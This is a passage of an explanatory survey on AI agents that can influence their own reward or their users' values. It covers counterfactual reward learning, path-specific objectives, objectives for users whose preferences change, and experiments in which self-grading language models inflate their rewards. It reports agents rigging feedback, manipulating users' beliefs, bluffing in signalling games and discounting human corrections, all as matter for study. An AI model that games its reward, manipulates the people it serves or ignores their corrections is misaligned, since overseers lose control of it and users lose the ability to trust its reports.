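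When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither of them. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn only 0.7. If the agent doesn't ask, the banker function keeps half the weight, so the agent scores 4.9 for taking the money, which is worth nothing under the doctor function.

The third case is unriggable, but the agent can still influence what it learns. The father is nearer, so the standard agent asks him and saves two turns. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. It gets 5.2 when they agree, so its average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask the mother, but this scores only slightly more than the 4.9 it would get by taking the money without asking. It would take the money if the penalty per turn were more than 0.125.

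When the parents always agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable without any default policy, and the two agents behave identically.

These results depend on treating the mother's answer as correct, which the experiment does because the default policy goes to her. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would earn 5.2 in the third case and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The experiment also gives the counterfactual agent the right probabilities for the parents' answers, so it doesn't test whether an agent could work out for itself what someone would have said.

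### Choosing the default

The construction makes a learning process uninfluenceable with any default policy, even a bad one. If the forum bot's default were to send everyone the password, the bot would conclude that everyone who could copy it out had the right to enter. The bot would not have influenced this conclusion, because the designers had already built it in.

A default policy doesn't have to be good at the task. Armstrong and O'Rourke return to the concert robot that gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Their default policy is to check every guest's ID and then serve drinks at random. This would score −1 per guest on average, since each check loses a point and the gains and losses from random sales cancel out, but it would reveal every guest's age. The robot gains a point for serving anyone who would have had a wristband under the default policy and loses a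 point for serving anyone else.

Extra wristbands no longer help, because they don't change who would have passed an ID check. In the example, a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times in three. Serving someone who looks old enough is therefore worth $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$ on average, and serving someone who looks too young is worth $-1/3$. The robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults, without needing to ask for ID.

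Doing nothing is a simple default policy, but people may reveal little about their wishes to a machine that does nothing. Everitt and Hutter warn that a counterfactual agent can't ask for the particular information it needs. It gets that information only if the default policy would have led to a situation where people provide it. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default that seeks knowledge, or one that acts at random. A default that pressured people for answers would hurt nobody, because the agent only imagines following it, but the imagined people might answer out of fear.

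An unusual default can also be misleading. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes using a chance event that the AI can't affect. For example, a button might set off explosives unless a random process has a very unlikely outcome. The AI then plans for the rare case in which the button fails. Paul Christiano replied that such an AI's behaviour would depend heavily on what people do in extremely improbable situations. If a button that should work 99.999999% of the time failed, they would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. The third envelope has a similar problem. Engineers who had expected to switch on an agent might spend the hour finding out why it wasn't running instead of writing anything.

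### Ignoring some effects and keeping others

A designer may want to protect something other than a reward function from an agent's influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs an agent should promote, but they can remove the agent's reason to promote any particular belief.

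To do this, they divide the state into a delicate part, $Z$, and the rest, $S$. A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action on the reward except those that pass through $Z$. Let $a$ be the action the agent is considering, $\bar a$ a default action, and $\pi$ the policy it expects to follow afterwards. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

the total reward if the agent took action $a$ but the delicate variables developed as they would have done after $\bar a$.

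In the causal diagram, the method removes the arrows from the agent's actions and the rest of the state to later values of $Z$. No path then runs from an action through $Z$ to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its present value when they score a plan, pushing the person doesn't clear the short way in the scoring, so the agent takes the long way.

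If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way, because the person is already in the river. The experimenters tested it with a 10% chance of a random action at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It averaged 1.43 in ordinary reward, or 0.9 after subtracting a penalty of 11 for each push. The standard agent scored −1 with the same penalty. Designers could use the penalty alone in a case this simple, but the method is meant for variables where they can't say what the penalty should be.

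Designers can estimate how the delicate variable would have developed without the agent by simulating a trusted default policy, predicting the variable's usual course from the present state, or holding the variable at its present value. Several earlier designs are versions of this method. Counterfactual reward learning simulates a default policy, with the reward function as the delicate variable. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function at its present value. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default, but draws a separate action from it.

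### No incentive, but still an effect

Removing an agent's reason to change something doesn't stop the agent from changing it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. A puzzle box is stable: it opens easily with the right pressure in the right places, but someone could use it as a mallet without opening it.

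They tested the method on a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal to the service, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The designers treated preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the natural course of preferences slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably affecting loyalty. Simulating a default policy did marginally better than the other two.

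The simulated users' tastes still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, since it showed them the same topics more often. The simulation is unstable by design and doesn't measure how real users change, but it shows that an agent can shift people's tastes without any incentive to do so.

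A path-specific objective can also remove influence that people want. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested such an objective in two small signalling games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In one, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and chooses whether to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees the choice and attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Always defending earns 2.9 points on average and honesty earns 2.8, so a weak signaller bluffs. When the experimenters remove the signaller's influence on its opponent during training, only the point for the suitable move is left, and the signaller learns to be honest.

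In the other game, the signaller knows a number and its partner has to guess it. The signaller can earn reward only by influencing the guess, so it learns nothing when that path is removed, not even to report the number truthfully. Sahbane and colleagues got better results with a monitor that checked each new policy and rejected deceptive ones. With the monitor, the signaller learned the best honest policy in both games. But the monitor needed a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

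*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that designers can always make an agent indifferent to a chosen variable, in the extreme case by deleting all of its goals. The hard part is keeping the agent useful.

### Knowing what would have happened

A counterfactual agent needs a causal model because it never observes the world in which the default policy ran. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think the agent can estimate the hypothetical rule if the process that produces it is learnable and stable. A user's editing habits might meet this condition on a small board. Over several years, though, an agent's work could change its user's circumstances so much that her present behaviour would be poor evidence of what she would have done without it.

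The problem is harder for path-specific objectives. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, for effects more than one step ahead, experiments alone can't establish how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate variable. An experimenter can try the action or the default, but can't make the delicate variable respond to the default while everything else responds to the action in the same episode. A simulator can, which made the recommender test possible. Designers of a real recommender would need further assumptions. They would also have to draw the causal graph, find a way to observe people's beliefs, and decide which parts of a person's mind to treat as delicate, which is partly an ethical question.

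This approach also requires a lot of computation. Everitt and Hutter note that the agent must simulate the results of its own plan and the data it would have received under the default policy, then train its reward predictor on that data. In principle, it has to repeat this at every step.

### Corrections that the default would not have prompted

A counterfactual agent may ignore a genuine correction. Suppose a delivery robot's default is to stay in its depot. It learns to cross a customer's lawn, and she edits its reward function to forbid this. If the robot had stayed in the depot, she would have had no reason to edit anything. The robot is therefore still scored by the unedited reward function, which allows it to cross the lawn, so it keeps crossing.

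Everitt, Hutter and colleagues name this as a drawback of the method. The agent discounts changes that its own behaviour caused, which prevents rigging but also makes it discount the many corrections people make because of what it has done. If the default policy had delivered parcels across lawns, it would have prompted the customer's edit too, and the agent would not have discounted it. But designers can't choose a default that makes every mistake the agent might make.

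Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that a policy counterfactual isn't useful if people are to have actual control of the agent. They instead base the reward on real events whose probability the agent can't affect. In the concert example, a human checks about one guest in a hundred at random. The robot gains a point for serving a guest the human has checked and found to be an adult, and loses one if the checked guest is too young. Sales to unchecked guests don't affect the reward. Real checks now determine the reward, and the robot still does best by serving only guests it believes are adults. This works where designers can find such an event, but it doesn't let the customer forbid the lawn whenever she likes.

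Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose combining counterfactual learning with TI-ignoring planning. The combined agent plans as if its learning rule will never change, so it has no reason to stop anyone from replacing that rule. Unlike an ordinary TI-ignoring agent, it can still predict what people would have wanted and prepare for several possibilities.

If the robot keeps crossing the lawn, its user can therefore replace the counterfactual rule with one that always returns the current reward function. The robot then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent and obeys her edit. The replacement has to bypass the counterfactual rule, which would ignore it too. Like other TI-ignoring agents, though, the robot won't protect its learning rule from accidents.

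## Values that people change, and that an agent can change in them

A customer who forbids a robot to cross her lawn changes its reward function, but she may never have wanted a robot on the grass, in which case her own values haven't changed. Suppose the robot also does her shopping, and after a year she no longer enjoys walking to the market. Her own values have now changed, and the robot helped to change them. An uninfluenceable learning process, which only reveals facts that the agent can't change, suits the lawn case. In the market case, designers must first decide whether the robot should serve her old values or her new ones.

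### Is there a fixed fact to learn?

One side in a long dispute holds that a person's values already exist, implicit in the way her brain works. An observer could interpret the same brain as pursuing many different goals, but some interpretations are more natural than others, and a preference for simple explanations should pick out the right ones. On this view, inverse reinforcement learning is sound in principle because values cause behaviour, so an agent can infer values from behaviour.

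The other side holds that people construct their long-range values through reflection. Someone who has never wondered what civilisation should look like in a million years has no hidden answer for an observer to find. Her brain produces her behaviour today and would produce a considered view after long reflection. But that later view can't have caused today's behaviour, so an agent that tries to infer the view from the behaviour will get it wrong.

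The two sides may be right about different values. Narrow values concern things such as having a pleasant time or staying in control of one's machines. They exist now and affect behaviour, though they may be inconsistent. Ambitious values concern how the world should be in the long run, and have to be coherent enough to rank whole futures. The first side objects that nobody has a reason to care about the outcome of her reflection unless she already values that outcome. The second side can agree, because the wish to reflect well is a narrow value that exists today, even though it doesn't include the values she will reach by reflecting.

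Psychology gives each side some support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences helps create them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Choosing something also tends to make people like it more, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. But the paper also describes abstract values, such as security and benevolence, that people in many cultures share and that last over time.

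Each kind of value is hard for an agent to serve. Narrow values may look incoherent to an agent more capable than the person who holds them. Ambitious values require a process of reflection that designers trust, and if they had one, they could use it directly to decide what the agent should do. A default policy doesn't remove the difficulty. A person would want to be comfortable under almost any default, but her considered view of the far future could depend on whom she had met and what she had read.

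*The limits of corrigibility* gives an example in which a helper has to shape the values of the person he serves. An ageing billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity, but has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good. He asks his valet to teach him, then to help him choose. The valet could draw his attention to administrative costs, to animals or to whichever cause moves him most. Each would fit the values he has now, so the valet can't decide between them by finding out more about those values.

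### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process,

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

This model extends the ordinary one with a set $\Theta$ of states of mind, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The agent's actions can move a person from one state to another. Any of these reward functions can score any event, including one that happens while the person is in a different state of mind. A sober person can therefore judge what she would do when drunk.

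Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the score that $R_\theta$ gives to step $t$. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected value of

$$r_0(\theta) + r_1(\theta) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two selves score the system's actions as follows:

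| Who is judging | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want to see the theories even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them. Over three steps, natural Bob gives 30 to a system that does nothing and −300 to one that always shows the theories. Influenced Bob gives the same two systems −300 and 300. The problem is normatively ambiguous because the two Bobs rank the systems in opposite order.

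It seems natural to let whichever Bob exists at each moment judge that moment. If $\theta_t$ is his state of mind at step $t$, this is the real-time reward objective,

$$r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_1) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1}).$$

Over $H$ steps, a system that does nothing gets a total reward of $10H$. A system that always shows Bob the conspiracy theories gets −100 at the first step, while Bob is still natural, and 100 at each step after that. Doing nothing gives the higher total over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing the theories gives the higher total over three (100 versus 30). The system therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has at least three steps left. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long period implicitly use this objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

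Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world does not avoid the problem, because designers still have to choose a rule for scoring whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once designers have chosen this rule, they can always rewrite the decision problem as an ordinary Markov decision process by storing the history in the state. If they score each moment by the values Bob holds at that moment, they have chosen real-time reward.

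A defender of that objective could accept the result, because if influenced Bob really gains 100 at every step, perhaps he is better off. But this assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, and a second example shows how much depends on that assumption. One self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the other gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, yet the objective favors influence. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50 in real-time reward. Influencing the person at every step but the last earns 185, because it keeps her in the state of mind in which she scores both actions higher.

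Adjusting the scores doesn't help much. Natural Bob could give the theories a much lower score, so that converting him would never be worthwhile. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Letting the first self decide

Designers can remove the reward for making Bob easy to please by scoring every step with $R_{\theta_0}$, the reward function he has at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward objective. It resembles TI-ignoring planning, but a TI-ignoring agent adopts the person's new reward function whenever it plans again.

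If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to lose interest, it makes him a conspiracy theorist again, because it still scores outcomes by the values he started with. The paper calls this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot could similarly keep a patient in unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed at first. Retraining the system on new feedback might not end the lock-in, since a locked-in person may sincerely ask for more of the same.

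An assistant that serves a person's initial values can also change those values. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. His initial reward function favors making him a poet and keeping him one. Once he is a poet, however, he hates it and scores his life at −10 per step.

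The assistant is rewarded for getting Derek to write poetry and gains nothing from changing his mind. His misery is a side effect of the poetry. A reward function that ignores later changes of mind therefore doesn't stop an agent from causing them. It also doesn't limit how unhappy Derek later becomes.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, each sum runs over all $H$ steps. The policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing, and $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of the person's states of mind.

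| Objective | What the agent maximises, on average | Why it seems right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards creating a self that gives high scores |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so the agent can create its own judge |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | Later changes of mind can't raise the score | Locks values in, or makes later selves miserable |
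| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)$ | People can change as they would have without the agent | Gives no credit for improving on that course, and may still push people off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, provided that $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Forbids any influence on how the person changes | Often permits only inaction |
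| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$ for the present step only | An agent that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Misses delayed harm and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ | One state of mind, $\theta^*$, is the right judge | Someone has to choose $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every $\theta$ rates at least as highly as inaction | No self loses by the agent's presence | Often permits only inaction |

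The final reward objective can go wrong in a single step. If the system shows Bob the theories, the changed Bob rates that step 100, whereas natural Bob rates it 10 if the system does nothing. The paper compares this objective to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her.

Natural shifts reward resembles the path-specific objectives that ignore an agent's effects on delicate parts of the world. An assistant optimising it would still make Derek a poet, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, and his ambitious self wants the poetry. Privileged reward has the same result if the designers privilege the ambitious Derek's values. They could instead choose the values of an idealised Derek who knows more and thinks faster, but they would then have to work out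 what he would want, which is again the problem of ambitious values.

In a third example, a website can show its user news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases her more at first, but it makes her lose trust in the site, which lowers later rewards. The table shows what an optimal system does in each example if Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious and the website's user starts out trusting.

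| Objective | Bob | Derek | Website user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Shows the theories, given at least three steps | Leaves him alone | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Shows the theories | Encourages poetry, then stops at the last step | Shows news |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Shows clickbait |
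| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

Under final reward, the assistant stops encouraging Derek just before the end, so that he is ambitious when he judges the years of poetry. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three examples, and they do so by always choosing the default action, which for the website is news. The examples are tiny, and their numbers were chosen for the paper. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

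### How far ahead to plan

Some researchers have proposed short planning horizons to protect against influence, while others have suggested longer ones. To compare these proposals, Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of the states of mind she goes through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences her.

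This notion of an incentive is broader than the instrumental control incentive that a causal influence diagram can reveal, because it includes side effects. Suppose designers reward an agent for acting as randomly as possible. The agent gains nothing from changing people's tastes, but if random actions change them, every optimal policy does so, and the objective therefore counts as creating an incentive to change them. The simulated recommender that shifted its users' interests while choosing articles at random is a similar case.

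The paper's horizon theorem covers finite, deterministic problems with two possible reward functions, where a particular action causes the change and nothing reverses it. Let $g$ be the average real-time reward per step that some policy earns in the long run after the change. Let $n$ be the best average that any policy earns without it. If

$$g - n > \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence over any sufficiently long horizon. Bringing about the change may be expensive, but the agent pays that cost once and collects the gain at every later step.

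Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the arithmetic is the same. If the system shows him the theories, it loses 110 at the first step, because it gets −100 instead of 10. It then gains 90 at every later step.

A shorter horizon can remove this incentive. It can also prevent some influence, since an agent that plans over five steps can't learn a strategy that takes ten. But it also makes the agent ignore delayed harms. The website that plans one step ahead shows clickbait because it doesn't count the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, though a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to addict its users.

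Influence can become worthwhile as the horizon grows, then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested only at 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive to influence.

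It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video service picks each recommendation for its predicted effect on how long the user will keep watching that session. The system looks myopic because it considers one choice at a time. But if engineers keep retraining the predictor on the sessions that the system's own choices produce, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy of a full long-term planner. The paper shows this for a simplified service with stable users, and real services are more complicated.

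### Changes that every self would accept

Three of the eight objectives lean on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. ParetoUD uses this comparison to permit influence that nobody would object to. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would expect from policy $\pi$. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

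Among the policies that pass this test, the agent picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some self and at least as good for all the rest.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to become either. Taylor will prefer whichever career the system encourages, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. But the future cook, the future teacher and the undecided Taylor all think that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system encourage either career. It doesn't compare one self's scores with another's, so a self gets no advantage from having larger scores.

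In most of the paper's examples, though, only inaction passes the test. Natural Bob is worse off if the system ever shows him the conspiracy theories, so he vetoes any policy that does. The test also gives a veto to every state of mind that some policy could produce, including those the agent would never bring about. For example, the system must not recommend a good history book to natural Bob if a conspiracy-theorist Bob would prefer no recommendation, even though nobody intends to make Bob a conspiracy theorist.

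Kanwal and Tran object that a rule like this will probably recommend inaction in most real situations. That would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users use it to change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very conservative, and suggest that if it permits nothing useful, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### When the same numbers deserve different answers

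In the paper, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy, or leave her alone. When tired, she values being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. When energised, she values being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100. Bob's problem has the same values, actions and transitions.

Many people would side with energised Diana but with natural Bob. An objective based only on the mathematics must treat the two cases alike, so it can't match both judgments. A single general-purpose assistant could face both cases on the same day. Not everyone shares the intuition about Diana, who may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.

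Designers could add the missing information, such as whether exercise or false claims caused the change. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could capture everything relevant in practice, since methods that learn people's preferences also pick up their moods, biases and mistaken beliefs. Their own model is limited too, because its reward functions score events in the world and a person can't use them to directly express a preference about how her values should change.

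One way to judge a change in someone's values is by the method used to bring it about. Lies, threats and slanted evidence are easy to condemn, and an AI system could learn to avoid them. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that a list of forbidden methods is useless if the system can talk anyone into anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation. The essay concludes that the system would have to know roughly what values the person ought to end up with, and so would need to have already solved most of the problem of human values.

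In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano proposed looking at what the system is trying to do. If he asked the system about its purpose and it answered that it wanted to make him value something, he would tell it to stop, and a system that was trying to help him would stop. A manipulative system would have to lie elaborately to keep him from finding out. The essay's author replied that truthful answers can mislead too. For example, the valet could truthfully say that he was only helping the billionaire write his will.

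Another reader described a harder case, in which an honest system has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. The system offers to explain the arguments for a new value and does so as clearly as it can, which also makes them very persuasive. The user questions it, gets honest answers, and ends up convinced of something false.

The reader also asked whether the system should answer to its user as she was when she first switched it on or as she is now. Christiano chose the present user, so that she can keep correcting it. The reader objected that small errors could then add up, because once the system has changed her values, nothing would return them to what they were. Christiano agreed that her values could change, and wanted the system to change them only in the ways she wants. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the past few centuries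 had altered people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will. If so, AI's influence would be less unusual, but people might still have good reason to limit it.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems can't avoid shaping people's preferences, and propose regulating how they do it. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Their model tracks her beliefs separately, so it can distinguish a change of taste from a change of information. It also separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as the framing of options, so that designers can trace an effect to one or the other.

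The system then tries to improve the person's well-being over time, but only by policies that respect certain limits on how it changes her. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. Someone might work longer hours to support his family until the job begins to harm the family. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers disagree at each step in the context $s_t$, a whole history $\tau$ must satisfy

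$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

where $\gamma$ can give distant conflicts less weight and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict that the designers will tolerate. Another limit is reflective endorsement, which restricts how much the person may regret the history when she looks back on it from her final state of mind.

Neither limit would protect Bob. A committed conspiracy theorist may have wants, goals and values that agree perfectly, and he would look back on his conversion with approval. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final reward objective, because the agent can help to create the person who later judges the change. The proposal also calls for limits on manipulation and for beliefs that stay grounded in evidence, and those would have to protect Bob instead. Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as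 a sketch and leave designers to choose how to measure disagreement and how much to allow.

### Assistants in a society whose norms are moving

Lock-in can also happen by degrees, to a whole population. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal AI assistant. For one person, let $V$ be her values, $M$ her assistant's picture of them, and $E$ the values that would serve her best in present conditions. All three are points in the same space, and they move according to

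$$\dot V = \alpha (M - V) + w (E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda (V - M).$$

The person adapts to her surroundings at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its model of her at rate $\lambda$, so the model is always slightly out of date. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but in the equations $\alpha$ measures how strongly the assistant pulls her towards that model.

If conditions drift at a constant velocity $v$, her values end up trailing behind them by a distance of

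$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\lVert v\rVert.$$

At the paper's default settings, $w$ is 0.05 and both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1, so she trails by 40 steps' worth of drift. Without the assistant's pull, she would trail by 20. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 increases the lag to 120, while raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 instead reduces it to 24. The paper proves that the combined error of user and assistant always grows with $\alpha$.

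She has little reason to notice. In the model, how often she relies on the assistant depends on how well its picture of her matches her, and the mismatch between the two is only $\lVert v\rVert/\lambda$. With the default drift of 0.002 per step, she would use it more than 99% of the time, no matter how far the two of them had fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The effect compounds if institutions follow people's values. Let $\kappa$ be the rate at which they do so, and $v_0$ the drift that outside forces would cause alone. Society then changes at the rate

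$$\frac{v_0}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

For example, if $\kappa$ equals $w$, norms move at half the outside rate when assistants exert no pull, and at a third of that outside rate when $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$.

These results follow largely from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues didn't measure whether real assistants do this. They also assume that at any time some set of values fits conditions best, which is a privileged reward function that changes over time. They disclaim any ethical conclusion from this, and note that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. But their suggested remedy also depends on the assumption that some values fit best. The assistant would weaken its pull, and update its model of the user's values faster, whenever those values didn't fit her surroundings.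 To do that, it would have to judge which values fit, and it would give a dissenter's values less support when they differed from those around her.

### Preferences on a path fixed in advance

Mathematical guarantees are easier to obtain if preferences change independently of the agent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed a fixed preference, to a game of $T$ rounds in which the human's preference may change from round to round. As in the original game, only the human sees her preference, and the assistant responds to her actions. The sequence of preferences is settled before the first round, so neither player can alter it.

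Under that condition, the paper gives efficient algorithms for both players. In the long run, the players' average reward is at least about 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned on the same sequence. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

The guarantee fails if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the assistant has to name the current one, and the human can send only two signals. The assistant can have a better-than-even chance of naming a preference only if one of the signals leads it to that answer more than half the time. At most two preferences can meet this condition, so the assistant has at most an even chance of naming the third. An opponent who knows how the players choose can pick a preference that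 fails the condition in every round and hold their average score to at most one half.

The rarest preference came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two, chosen in hindsight, would have scored at least 2/3 per round. Over $T$ rounds, the players score at least $T/6$ less than this code on average, a loss of at least 1/6 per round however long they play.

Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat their assistants, so this doesn't show that learning is hopeless when preferences respond to the assistant, but a guarantee would need some assumption about how preferences respond. The game also scores each round by the human's preference in that round, which is the real-time reward objective. This does no harm while the sequence of preferences is fixed. If the assistant could affect the sequence, it could earn a perfect score by making her want the same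 thing every time.

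## What trained AI systems do when they can affect their feedback

An assistant that earns reward for satisfying its user can earn more by making her easier to satisfy. Whether a real system learns to do this depends on how its developers train it. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, the model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training then adjusts the model in proportion to

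$$(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $r$ is the score and $b$ is a running average of recent scores. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. The formula uses only the size of the score, so an answer that fools the rater gets the same boost as a good answer with the same score.

The algorithm pushes the model towards whatever gets thumbs-ups, even though its designers may think of a thumbs-up as evidence about what a user wants. A direct learner would treat it as evidence, but this formula has no hidden value to learn about and no likelihood that could discount a misleading thumbs-up.

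Experiments on trained AI systems that can affect their feedback can support three different conclusions. The first is that the system has an incentive, meaning that some behaviour would earn better feedback without serving the intended goal. The second is that the system has learned this behaviour, meaning that training has made it more common. The third, a stronger claim, is that the system has a deliberate aim, meaning that it behaves this way because it expects to affect the feedback.

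### Models that grade themselves

In the simplest case, a model sets its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) first prove that this gives the model an incentive to inflate its reward. The argument resembles the one about the hedonistic agent, which does best by installing a utility function that always returns 1. A model that grades its own answers can give itself the full reward of 1 at every step. If honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1, the model gives up an average of at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ with each honest step.

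They then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from tying the grade to the reward.

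On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its self-grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and linking the grades to reward added about 0.37. On film reviews and arithmetic, where right answers are clear, the honest condition produced almost no inflation, but the selfgrade condition still inflated grades for film reviews by about 0.20.

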